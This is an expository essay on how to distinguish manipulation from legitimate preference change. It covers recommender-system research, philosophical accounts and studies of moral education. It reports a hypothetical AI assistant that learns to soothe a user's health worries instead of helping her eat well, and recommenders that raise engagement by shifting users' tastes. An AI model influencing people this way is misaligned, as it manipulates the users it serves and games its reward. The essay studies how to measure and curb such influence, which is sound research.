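# Hard cases for telling manipulation from acceptable preference change

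## Preference change, manipulation and the four tests

A preference change is a change in what a person wants or values. People's preferences change throughout their lives, often because of other people, such as parents, teachers, friends, therapists, preachers, advertisers, and more recently the designers of software that picks what a person watches. Manipulation is influence that stops short of force but that people tend to resent when they discover it. Some preference changes result from manipulation and most do not, but there is no agreed rule for telling them apart. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, based on whether the person would have changed anyway, whether she approves of the change, how the change came about, and whether the influence was open. The harder cases include raising a child, psychotherapy, quitting smoking, political radicalization, religious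 conversion, and apps that build habits.

Nora Ammann, a researcher on AI alignment, compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it at first, and once dozed through part of a concert he went to with a friend who loves it. But he suspects that the music holds something he has not yet grasped, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually loves it as she does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz, and comes to love it through the coercive psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs the cult uses on its members. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, the software that selects what a platform shows each user, shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz. Within weeks Finley is going to concerts and reading books about it. Daniel's change looks fine to nearly everyone and Elsa's looks wrong, while Ammann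 places Finley's somewhere in between.

All three end up loving the same music, so the difference cannot lie in the music. Ammann gives another reason not to judge such changes by their result, since the change also alters the standard by which the person judges. Someone indifferent to jazz would call Daniel's weeks of listening a waste, while someone who loves it would call them well spent, and it is not obvious whose opinion should count.

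A change in what a person values is different from a change only in what she believes about the facts. If Daniel learned that a club near his flat had stopped charging for its jazz nights, he might start going even though his taste had not changed. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish cognitive states, which represent how the world is, from conative states, which concern how it ought to be. In practice the two are hard to separate. People who come to love jazz also pick up beliefs about it, and Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, admit that researchers often use "preference" for beliefs and moods as well. The distinction still matters because a false belief has an obvious fault, while a new desire, such as Elsa's love of jazz,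 can't be false and usually has no obvious fault.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* starts with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing rather than another and has run out of reasons to give her. He might make her feel guilty, exaggerate, threaten to sulk, do her a small favour so that she feels she owes him, or get her to doubt her own judgment. Most people would call these tactics manipulative. Rational persuasion, by contrast, gives someone reasons and leaves the decision to her. Coercion changes her options, typically by a threat. Manipulation, as the philosopher Joseph Raz put it, leaves the options unchanged and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preference, or adopts goals". Some influence is none of the three. A man who dresses up for a job interview is neither arguing nor threatening, but it would be odd to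 say that he manipulates the panel. Irving also wants only an act from Tonya, and he may get it without changing anything she values, so an account of manipulation that fits his case may need to be adapted before it applies to Elsa's.

Anyone judging a preference change can ask four questions about it:

1. Would the person's preferences have developed this way without the influence? (the natural-trajectory test)
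2. Did she approve of the change beforehand, does she approve of it afterwards, or would she approve of it with full information and calm reflection? (the endorsement test)
3. Did the change come about through her own reasoning, and could she have stopped or redirected it? (the process test)
4. Did the influencer openly declare the influence, or would it still have worked if he had? (the disclosure test)

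### The natural-trajectory test

People's tastes drift even without the influence being judged, so the natural-trajectory test takes the course they would otherwise have followed as its baseline and treats an influence as suspect if it moves them off that course. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for recommenders. Its concern is that a system that learns to maximize engagement over a long period gains by moving users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. Engagement figures don't measure this, because they would look excellent even if a platform completely overwrote a user's tastes, as long as the user kept clicking.

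They chose some shifts they were prepared to trust, which they call safe shifts, and measured how far a recommender's effects depart from those, rather than trying to define a bad shift. One candidate for a safe shift is no shift at all, which treats every departure from the user's initial preferences as a possible problem. They call this very crude, and a system built to minimize such departures would work to keep people's preferences from changing. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, make a related objection, using the example of a news recommender, which helps its readers by changing what they think.

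The other candidate baseline, natural preference shifts, changes over time. Ideally, it would describe how a user's preferences would change if she had access to all content, could take it all in, and had full control over how her tastes developed. No such user exists to supply the data, so the researchers instead estimate the preferences the same user would develop if the recommender showed her items at random.

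The measure itself is short. A vector $u_t$ stands for the user's preferences at step $t$, a vector $x_t$ for the item she picks, and the product $x_t^{\top}u_t$ for the value she gets from it. Write $\pi$ for the recommender's policy (its rule for choosing what to show), $u_t^{\pi}$ for the preferences she develops under that policy, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ for the preferences on the baseline. The distance between the two courses is

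$$D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. Both terms concern the items she picked under the recommender. The first term values them by the tastes she developed there, and the second by the tastes she would otherwise have had. Suppose Finley watches ten jazz videos, gets a value of 0.9 from each, and would have got 0.2 from each after the same weeks of random videos. The distance is then 10 × 0.7 = 7.

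Unlike a geometrical distance, this measure can be negative, which happens if the person on the baseline would have liked the chosen items even more. It also registers only changes that bear on the items she picked. If a feed full of jazz left Finley with a new contempt for opera, and no opera ever came up, the measure would miss that change. Carroll and colleagues allow that other measures could be used instead.

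The researchers tested the measure on simulated users. One recommender used reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error to maximise long-run engagement, and reached a total engagement of 7.49. A short-sighted recommender that considered only the next choice reached 5.71. Judged by the tastes users would have had under random recommendations, the same choices were worth −1.09 and 2.01. The differences are 8.58 and 3.70, so the more engaging system had also moved users much further from their natural course. When the researchers added terms for both baselines to the first system's objective, its distance from that course fell to 0.71 and its engagement to 5.28. They describe this loss of engagement as slight, though it is nearly 30 percent. They also chose the rules by which the simulated users changed, adapting a model from economics, and set up the environment so that shifting users'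 tastes would increase engagement. The experiment therefore shows that the measure can detect the behaviour it was designed to detect, but not how far real platforms change people's tastes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the baseline a more general form. They imagine an AI system that does nothing at every step and call this the inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. A person's cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, so beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states, $\xi^{\theta}=(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1})$, that she might pass through over $H$ steps while the system does nothing. A policy $\pi$ then influences her if

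$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi)\neq\mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

The definition is part of their wider model of decisions under changing preferences, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which can describe both sinister and welcome influence with the same mathematics.

This definition counts any difference as influence, however small or welcome, so showing that someone was influenced is not enough to show that they were manipulated. Without his friend, Daniel might well have stayed bored by jazz for life, in which case his change departs from the baseline as surely as Finley's does. Comparing against the baseline can also miss manipulation, since a love of jazz would have been Elsa's natural course if she had grown up inside the cult. Carroll and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that the natural evolution need not be a good one, and that a system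 tied to it cannot help people improve on it.

It is also unclear what "without the influence" means. For Finley it could mean the same platform with a random feed, no platform, or whatever Finley's friends would have been playing that month. Each gives a different baseline and possibly a different verdict. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues proposed that a large departure from the safe shifts should prompt a closer look and be penalized when training a recommender. They accept that the penalty will sometimes fall on harmless changes, since no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete. Because the baseline is so unsettled, the closer look is easier to defend than the penalty.

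### The endorsement test

Ashton and Franklin think the idea of penalizing the wrong kind of preference shift is promising, but that the random feed is a poor way to carry it out. Their main objection is that the baseline leaves out what the user thinks of the change. Some people like what a recommender does to their tastes. They argue that causal analysis can't separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones without knowledge of what the user wants her preferences to be.

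Under the endorsement test, a change is acceptable if the person approves of it. The approval may come before the change, as it did for Daniel, who wanted to come to love jazz. Finley had no view in advance, so Finley's change fails a strict version of the prior test, which requires approval beforehand, but passes a lenient version, which requires only that the person didn't object. Many ordinary changes of taste also happen without the person having a view in advance.

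A person may also approve of a change only afterwards, but this is weak evidence that the change was acceptable. Elsa presumably approves of loving jazz now, and may be grateful to the cult. But her approval is self-confirming because it comes from the preferences the cult produced. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which a woman named Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about health works better for this than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, without guilt, and satisfied. She endorses what happened, though she would have been horrified by it at the start. If only her final evaluation counts, the assistant can justify any change by getting her to approve of it, but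 if only her initial evaluation counts, she can never legitimately change her mind.

Daniel's later approval is self-confirming too, since he values those weeks of listening because he now loves jazz. So the problem with Elsa's approval can't be only that it comes from her new preference, and self-confirming approval shouldn't be dismissed altogether. Later approval seems to deserve weight when there is some other reason to think the preference arose in an acceptable way, and little weight when there isn't.

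We also need to specify what a person approves of. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, central to his account of what a person is. Ashton and Franklin arrange the possibilities in a grid. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure, and someone who enjoys it and is glad she does has what they call a righteous one. Dislikes divide the same way. They also separate attitudes about present preferences from attitudes about future ones. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A person can disapprove of a guilty pleasure, however, and still not want to lose it. Finally, people can have preferences about what causes their tastes to change. A person may be happy for learning or experience to reshape her tastes but unwilling for an outsider's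 scheming to do it.

Franklin and colleagues define a meta-preference as a preference about what one's preferences are or will be. They call preferences about how preferences form "preference-change preferences". In a broad sense, "meta-preference" covers both, which makes it wider than second-order desire. The distinction explains how Elsa, once out of the cult, might without contradiction be glad that she loves jazz and furious about the drugs that led her to love it.

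Idealized approval is what the person would approve of with full information, enough time, calm reflection and no pressure. Using it as the test is meant to avoid the bias of relying on the person's view at a particular moment. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed a version for AI-generated statements, which counts a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. With a standard like this, an observer can discount what Elsa says inside the cult without having to favor what she wanted before she joined.

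Franklin and colleagues point out that the ideal conditions are themselves a choice. Some people feel that their true preferences show up when they are emotional or hurried, and for them a calm, fully informed self is unfamiliar and has no special authority. So we need to know a person's meta-preferences before we can say what her idealized preferences are. Reflection also might not lead to a single answer, and in practice nobody can ask the idealized self what she prefers.

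Ashton and Franklin suggest a more practical approach, in which a recommender that can predict its effect on a user's tastes could ask for her consent first, somewhat as film classifications warn viewers about what they are going to see. They acknowledge that a system could influence the user's meta-preferences and then obtain her genuine consent to the rest. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them. If it is easy, the endorsement test protects people much less than it appears to.

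### The process test

Ammann's own answer to the jazz cases is that a value change is more legitimate the more self-determined it is, meaning the more the person drove the process and remained able to slow, halt or redirect it. Daniel acted on his own initiative and could have given up after any concert. He also had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, a partial, anticipatory grasp of a good he could not yet fully appreciate. Elsa may have gone freely to her first meetings, but the cult's methods then wore away her ability to steer the process. Finley had no such early grasp to act on and passively took in what the feed supplied. The company had its own commercial reasons for supplying it, and the platform's design can encourage compulsive watching. All of this weakens Finley's control over the process, though far less than the drugs weakened Elsa's.

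Ammann offers this as a starting point and does not think that self-determination settles everything. One difficulty is that a person can have one part without the other. She may choose a ten-day silent retreat because its staff lock away her phone and car keys, and she knows she would otherwise leave on day three. She chose the process but cannot stop it. Most people would not say that the retreat manipulates her, which suggests that the power to correct course matters less when she has knowingly given it up.

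On an older version of the test, influence is manipulative if it bypasses reason. The philosopher Alfred Mele gives a clear example. A dean wants a professor named Beth to work harder, so he hires psychologists who brainwash her, implanting the attitudes of a tireless scholar and erasing the values that held her back. Her reasoning plays no part in the change. Few real cases are like this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difficulty of applying the idea to the others. If bypassing means that reason plays no role, none of Irving's tactics counts as manipulation, because Tonya still deliberates. If it means any non-rational influence on deliberation, then graphic warnings about texting while driving count, and so do appeals to imagine oneself in another's place. One could classify some appeals to emotion as rational, but deciding which ones is more or less the original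 problem.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, goes further and argues that manipulation need not damage reasoning in any way. He works through successive readings of the claim that manipulators bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities, and finds a counter-example to each:

- A politician with no religious belief quotes Scripture to win devout voters. He has not bypassed their reasoning, since he relies on them to infer that he is one of them.
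- Perhaps, then, manipulators interfere with reasoning by stirring up fear or compulsion. But a doctor can steer a patient away from a treatment by saying that 10 percent of patients die rather than that 90 percent survive. He stirs up nothing and merely uses a bias that she already had.
- Perhaps manipulators stop reasoning from serving the person's own ends. James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who believes that only God's existence gives him a reason to live. James gives him the best arguments for atheism, intending that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. Given what he believed, Jacques reasoned without a slip.
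- Perhaps reasoning should also track the reasons there really are, and Jacques's did not. So Gorin imagines a candidate who cares only about global warming, adopts popular positions on everything else purely to get elected, and argues for them well. He stipulates that these positions are also correct. Her voters have good reasons and act on them, and it still seems that she manipulated them.

In the last two cases, the influencer cares whether a reason will work, not whether it is sound, and uses sound reasons only because they work. If Gorin is right, a process test that examines only the influenced person's thinking will miss some manipulators.

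Gorin's examples all involve changing people's beliefs, and it is less clear that his argument applies to changes in what people value. Suppose Daniel's friend were a record dealer who played him the finest recordings and explained them superbly, solely to sell him records. Her motive would be poor, but Daniel would still hear what is good in the music and could stop whenever he liked, and many people would hesitate to say that she manipulated him into loving it. Gorin's argument does at least show that an influencer's aims can matter to whether the influence is manipulative, even when the person's own reasoning is sound.

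Two other families of account concern the process. According to trickery accounts, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty mental state. The philosopher Robert Noggle counts a belief, desire or emotion as faulty if it falls short of the relevant ideals, as when Iago makes Othello jealous without cause. This fits deception well, but applying it to preferences requires a standard for faulty desires, and philosophers disagree on whether that standard should be the manipulator's own or an objective one. According to pressure accounts, a manipulator imposes a penalty for refusing that is too small to count as coercion, as in emotional blackmail. These accounts don't cover Iago's manipulation, just as trickery accounts don't cover peer pressure. Several philosophers accept both and say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain why a single word covers the two.

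Accounts that depend on intentions also have trouble with Finley, because perhaps nobody at the platform meant to make anyone love jazz. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the point that trickery accounts suit people who use generative AI as a tool much better than they suit a system that manipulates without anyone intending it. The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes a looser requirement. In his view, a manipulator is someone who influences people while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to them. A company that measured only clicks could meet that description without planning to change anyone's taste.

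### The disclosure test

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that the person is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. They define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in their decision-making. Their *Online Manipulation* (2019) begins with examples of advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers, software that nudges workers, and psychological profiling in elections.

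The case for the test is that a person who doesn't know about an influence can neither consent to it nor resist it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* adds that awareness is one way to tell persuasion from manipulation, because someone hearing an argument generally knows that the other party wants to change her mind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) ties the test to the process test, claiming that deception and a lack of transparency always circumvent rational decision-making. "Always" looks too strong. Gorin imagines someone who plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. He spends the interval earning the friend's trust with true claims and sound advice, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Although the plan was secret, the friend's reasoning worked perfectly.

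The disclosure test has an actual form, which requires that the influencer declared what he was doing, and a hypothetical form, which requires only that the influence would still have worked if he had. The philosopher Alan Strudler has something like the hypothetical form in mind when he says that it is sufficient for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour only because she is unaware of the chain. The two forms can give different results. If Daniel's friend quietly hoped all along to convert him and never said so, she fails the actual form but passes the hypothetical one, because he would probably have laughed and gone to the concert anyway if she had told him.

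A third standard, the publicity principle, comes from the debate about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term "nudge", took the principle from the political philosopher John Rawls. It rules out any policy that a government would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. Whether an influence can be defended publicly is different from whether it still works once people know about it. A hospital might openly defend a rule that surgeons quote survival rates rather than death rates, but the framing might not sway a patient who had just had its effect explained to her.

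The philosopher Luc Bovens asked how specific disclosure has to be. An influencer can disclose a type of influence, by announcing that he uses such methods, or each instance of it, so that people can tell when it is happening to them. A cafeteria could put up a sign at the door saying that it arranges food to encourage healthy eating, or it could label the shelf where salad has replaced cake. Bovens thought that disclosing the type was too little, since a government could not make subliminal messages acceptable by announcing that it uses them. He also thought that labelling every instance was too much to ask, so he settled on requiring that a watchful person should in principle be able to spot each instance. Finley knows that platforms choose videos to hold people's attention, so the type of influence is disclosed, but Finley has no way of telling why this video about a saxophonist came up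 this evening.

The standard objection to the disclosure test is that people manipulate one another openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows exactly what the nagging is for. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as open. Some philosophers reply that the intention has to be hidden even if the influence isn't, but the teenager's intention is obvious too. Ashton and Franklin also side with those who hold that a person can be manipulated while knowing about it and understanding how it works. If Elsa's cult had disclosed its drugs and techniques, few people would drop their objection to it. An influence can therefore pass the test and still be manipulative.

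Openness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that the obvious method, asking people whether a system has been trying to change them, may prompt them to say yes. The people who built the system may not know whether it has been trying to either.

### Manipulation and wrongdoing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions that people conflate in everyday talk: which influences are manipulative, and which are wrong. The distinction is important for preference change. Ammann's notion of legitimacy concerns only how a change came about, and she explicitly leaves aside whether the new values are good. For example, someone could freely and openly cultivate a taste for humiliating people, with his own full approval. The taste would still be bad, even though nobody manipulated him.

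Manipulation can also be acceptable. Suppose a woman has left an abusive partner and is about to send a text to restart the relationship, and a friend manipulates her into putting the phone down. Many philosophers would say that the friend's act is wrong to some degree, that the good it does outweighs the wrong, and that it would have been better to reason with her if reasoning had a chance of working. Gorin goes further with the case of a doctor who exploits the way a choice is framed to get a severely depressed patient to make the decision that fits her own considered judgment. He calls this manipulation but denies that it is wrong even to a degree, because the patient is not responding well to reasons at the time and has good reason to make that decision. Allen Wood, another philosopher, argues for using the word "manipulation" neutrally, for objective facts about a situation that can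 then serve as reasons to condemn it or approve of it. On that usage, an act can be manipulation without being wrong, though some of Gorin's readers will feel otherwise.

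## Moral education: shaping a child who has no settled values yet

A small child gets many of her first values from her parents, unlike Daniel, Elsa and Finley, who were old enough to have tastes of their own before anyone influenced them. Nearly everyone thinks parents should pass on values, though some ways of doing it seem as bad as the methods of Elsa's cult. The four tests ought to distinguish the acceptable ways from the bad ones, but they suit people who already have preferences and can reason about them.

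Consider three children:

- Nell is four. Her parents want her to share her toys, so they praise her when she does, make it a rule that guests choose first, and take care to share things in front of her. Philosophers call this habituation.
- Omar is fifteen and eats meat. His aunt, a vegetarian, argues with him about it over several evenings. He argues back, and eventually gives up meat.
- Ruth is ten and boards at a school that exists to make its pupils loyal to the movement that runs it. Her teachers present the movement's doctrines as beyond doubt, keep out books that criticize them, and punish awkward questions. Most people would call this indoctrination.

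### The missing baseline

The natural-trajectory test needs a course that Nell's preferences would have followed without her parents' influence, and there isn't one. If they taught her nothing about sharing, she would pick up some attitude to it from her brother, her nursery or the television. A child who grew up with no such influences would barely develop. Even traits that seem part of childhood itself can vary with surroundings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood*, the psychologist Jean Piaget found that Swiss children thought animistically, treating lifeless things as alive, while the anthropologist Margaret Mead presented evidence that Pacific island children did not.

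Researchers can, however, compare one upbringing with another. *The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial of a German mentoring programme for primary-school children. The families lived in Bonn and Cologne, and each had a low income, parents without a university-entrance qualification, or a single parent. According to the working paper of the same title (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2018), the researchers offered a mentor to 212 of 590 eligible families, chosen at random, and kept the other 378 as a control group. The mentors were volunteers, mostly university students, who spent about an afternoon a week with the child for up to a year, cooking, visiting a zoo or just talking.

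The researchers measured what they call prosociality by combining how many tokens, exchangeable for toys, a child gave away in sharing games, how much the child trusted other people, and how considerate the mother judged the child to be. After the programme, children in the mentoring group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the controls, and two years later the gap was still 0.22. About a quarter of the mentoring group never got a mentor, and the estimated effect on those who did was larger, at 0.40. Most of the change came from sharing and trust, as the mothers' ratings rose too little to rule out chance.

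A control group is a better baseline than most applications of the natural-trajectory test have, and by this baseline the mentors moved the children off course. But the trial also included 122 better-off families without mentors, whose children scored 0.23 standard deviations above the controls, about the same as the mentored children. So the mentored children had moved from the course typical of poorer families to the one typical of richer families, and the data give no reason to call either course the natural one. Ordinary schooling isn't neutral either. Kosse, Rajan and Tincani found in *The Persistent Effect of Competition on Prosociality* that students who had just been through two years of competition in an educational experiment were less prosocial than others, and the difference persisted in a four-year follow-up.

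The researchers in the mentoring trial attribute roughly 40 percent of the children's gain in prosociality to contact with a more prosocial adult and another 20 percent to more time in activities such as conversation and games. This breakdown assumes that anything else the mentors changed was unrelated to these two factors, but other results are consistent with it. The mentors were much more prosocial than the mothers in these families, and the children whose mothers scored lowest gained most. Mentors and mothers hardly differed in patience or willingness to take risks, and the programme had no detectable effect on those traits. The children apparently grew more like the adults they spent time with. That seems harmless here, but Ruth may be coming to resemble her teachers in much the same way.

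Omar's baseline is easier to describe, because without his aunt he would probably have gone on eating meat. Ruth's is as uncertain as Nell's. She differs greatly from pupils at the schools nearby, but so does any child with unusual parents, including unusually good ones.

### The missing endorser

The endorsement test has a similar problem, because Nell is not yet able to endorse her upbringing. She would rather keep her toys, but that is not a considered view about what sort of person to become. In the doctoral thesis *Benign Manipulation in Education*, Inon (2022) discusses an explanation by the philosopher Tamar Schapiro. On Schapiro's account, an adult's decisions express a fairly stable self that has authority over her impulses, and a young child does not yet have such a self. Other philosophers are less strict. Amy Mullin thinks that even young children have some autonomy wherever their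 wishes are stable, they understand the options, and they can control themselves. Nell may meet this standard when she chooses whom to play with, but probably not when the question is whether to become generous.

Someone else could approve on the child's behalf, as parents did in the mentoring trial by giving written consent. This protects children from strangers, but it can't be used to judge the parents themselves. Ruth's parents presumably agreed to her school.

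Nell's later approval doesn't help much either. At thirty she will probably be glad that her parents taught her to share, and Ruth may be just as glad of her schooling, but each would be judging her upbringing by values it gave her. With Elsa, or a patient in psychotherapy, we can at least compare the person's later view with her earlier one. Idealized approval raises the same difficulty. If we ask what Nell would approve of if she were fully informed and reflected calmly, we are imagining someone who is no longer four and whose standards came from some upbringing.

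In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg points out that parents who try to raise a child as the future adult would wish face a circularity, because the adult's wishes depend on how they raise her. His solution starts with "rights in trust", which a child can't yet exercise but adults can already violate. A two-month-old baby can't walk down a street, but someone who cut off his legs would violate his right to do so later. Feinberg argues that a child likewise has a right to reach adulthood with her central choices, such as her religion and her work, still open, and nobody has to guess what she will choose to respect that right. He also thinks the problem is less circular than it looks, because children have their own temperament and talents and take a growing part in forming themselves, so parents can follow inclinations they didn't create.

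No upbringing can keep every future open, though. A girl who practises the violin for three hours a day can't also train as a gymnast, and one who tries a little of everything may never learn what devotion is like. Feinberg's argument is more convincing as a ban on closing off the most important choices than as a duty to preserve as many options as possible. He sometimes writes as if parents had that broader duty, which would count against the violin. The narrower ban counts heavily against Ruth's school but hardly at all against Nell's parents.

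### Habits before reasons

The process test is just as hard to apply to Nell. Her parents can tell her that other children like toys too, but for now the praise and the rule influence her more than that reason does. R. S. Peters, a British philosopher of education, discussed this problem in *Reason and Habit* (1974). He hoped that children would grow into adults who follow moral principles because they understand the reasons for them. But children acquire habits before they can understand the reasons, so they have to "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Peters called this the paradox of moral education. *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection* (Harðarson, 2021) notes that it isn't a logical contradiction. The puzzle is how training that doesn't depend on a child's reason could produce a reasoning adult, when it might be expected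 to produce an obedient one.

Harðarson finds an answer in John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher. In Locke's view, people are free in a basic sense when they can do what they will, but their will tends to follow whichever desire is strongest at the time. Locke describes a drunkard who sees that drink is ruining his health and his estate and still goes to the tavern. The drunkard needs to be able to hold off acting on a desire long enough to examine it, so that the examination can produce a stronger desire to do something else. Locke thought people acquire this ability by practice, starting in childhood.

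If Locke is right, some early habits prepare a child to reason and others don't. When Nell waits for her guest to choose, she learns to share, but she also practises the self-control she will need if she is ever to decide for herself whether the rule is a good one. Ruth practises not asking questions. Locke's own methods did not always respect a child's reason. He wanted parents to instil a love of praise by every means they could think of, and several commentators regard his programme as authoritarian. Yet he also told parents to reason with their children, who he believed could understand reasoning as early as they could understand language.

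Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, doubts that there is a paradox. She argues that it rests on misreading Aristotle as treating habituation as mindless drill that ends before teaching begins. Aristotle thought that habituation continues into adulthood and requires teachers, whereas drill would require only enforcers. Her main example is saying "please" and "thank you", which looks like a purely mechanical habit. She claims that the way parents usually instil even this habit encourages a child to reflect. This is plausible, since a child who is to say "thank you" at the right moments has to notice when someone has done her a favour.

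Both replies judge an upbringing over many years. On any given afternoon, Nell's parents fail a strict process test because she shares for their praise. Over ten years they may pass it, if they explain more as she understands more and let her argue with the rules. But judging them this way changes the test to cover what the process leads to as well as how each step works.

### Manipulating children for their own good

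Parents and teachers also use methods that would count as manipulation on most accounts. Inon writes that after one of his first days as a teacher, he thought he had never told so many lies in a day. He had told pupils they could do things when he wasn't sure they could, and had exaggerated the importance of exams. He calls such methods benign manipulation, meaning deception, trickery, pressure or similar influence that aims at the good of the person influenced. In one of his examples, parents driving home from the grandparents' house, a mile away, take a long detour so that their son will fall asleep. At two and a half, the boy asks why the drive home takes so much longer than the drive there.

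In another of Inon's examples, from Rousseau's *Emile*, the disclosure test and the process test give different results. Emile doubts that astronomy is any use. The next day his tutor takes him for a walk in the forest and pretends that they are lost, though they are just outside the town. Emile is hot and hungry, and cries. Then, with some prompting, he works out the direction of the town from the shadows at noon. The tutor hid what he was doing, and the lesson would have failed if he had announced it, so he fails both forms of the disclosure test. But Emile reached a true conclusion by his own reasoning.

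Several philosophers have thought that methods like these are more acceptable with children than with adults. Allen Wood says they can even be admirable when they train good habits. Marcia Baron once argued that an act can be manipulative when done to an adult but not when done to a child, though she ruled out terrifying children into good behaviour in almost all cases. Inon isn't convinced that age makes this difference. Suppose Jane hides a bag of sweets from her partner and her child, both of whom eat too many. If she manipulates her partner, it is hard to see why she doesn't also manipulate the child. Children may be easier to influence this way, but they are also easier to hit, and that doesn't make hitting them more acceptable. They may have less autonomy to violate, but they have some, and adults don't always exercise theirs either, for example when they order chips for lunch. Adults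 also have a reason to treat children as more responsible than they are, because this is partly how children learn responsibility. For example, they scold a small boy for opening another child's birthday presents, though he can't yet fully answer for what he does.

Inon would judge each case by its consequences, by whether it leaves the child or the adult with false beliefs about the situation, and by whether it breaches the trust between them. This seems about right for the detour, which is harmless, and for the false encouragement, which could make a teacher's praise worthless once pupils see through it. It is less useful for Ruth, because Inon measures trust by the norms of the relationship, and the norms at her school permit everything her teachers do.

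### Arguing with someone who can argue back

Omar's case is much easier. He had views before his aunt started, he knew what she was trying to do, and he could have changed the subject. Kelters (2022), in *Understanding the Ethics of Changing Moral Dispositions*, defends a version of the process test that explains why his aunt's influence seems acceptable. On this version, a person's moral dispositions ought to change because of reasons that she perceives as relevant. Other things being equal, a change is better the more such reasons play a part, and worst if none do. Omar passes this test comfortably, even though he departs from his baseline, as Daniel did.

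In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether arguments change what people do, using 1,332 university students in four large philosophy classes. Some studied the ethics of eating meat, while a control group studied the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a related video, and met for a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then checked campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among those who had studied meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that included meat fell from 52 to 45 percent, while in the control group it stayed at 52. In 2019, Daily Nous reported in *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* that the preliminary results showed no sign of a rebound during the two months of monitoring.

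The groups also differed in their opinions, with 43 percent of the meat group agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the controls. The students' moral views may have changed without their liking the taste of meat any less. The researchers say it is unclear which part of the teaching had the effect. The article may have persuaded the students, the video may have upset them, or they may have wanted to fit in with the others in the discussion. The differences between these explanations matter a great deal to the process test, but the receipts can't show which is right. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), a later study of 730 students, again linked the teaching to eating less meat, though half of those students also watched an advocacy video with footage from factory farms.

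### Telling indoctrination from the rest

*Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, examines a Chinese textbook reform intended partly to change students' political views. Provinces introduced the new high-school textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010, so the researchers could compare students who started high school just before and just after the change, while allowing for differences between provinces and between years. Among about 2,000 students surveyed at Peking University, those who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence that they also behaved differently was mixed. The effect on other students may have been smaller, because students at an elite university are the ones who had learned the material best.

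The influence worked in all three studies, and none of the effects was enormous, so the size of the change does not distinguish the textbooks from the mentors or the ethics class. The natural-trajectory test does not distinguish them either, because all three groups departed from their baselines. Older students are more likely than younger children to pass the endorsement test, whatever they learn. Oddly, the Chinese policy does better on the disclosure test than Emile's tutor, and arguably better than Nell's parents, who share a biscuit in front of her without telling her why. Few sixteen-year-olds read ministry documents, but the Chinese government did set out its aims in them, and the researchers used these to decide what to look for.

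The philosopher Michael Hand draws the line differently in *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018). He defines indoctrination as giving someone beliefs so that she holds them on some basis other than evidence and argument. He separates commitment to a moral norm, which is a matter of what one wants, feels and does, from the belief that the norm is justified. Nell's parents are so far only training a commitment, so they are not indoctrinating her. When teachers move on to beliefs, Hand thinks they should teach directively, aiming to persuade, wherever a norm has a sound justification. Where reasonable people disagree, he thinks teachers should explore the question without steering pupils to an answer.

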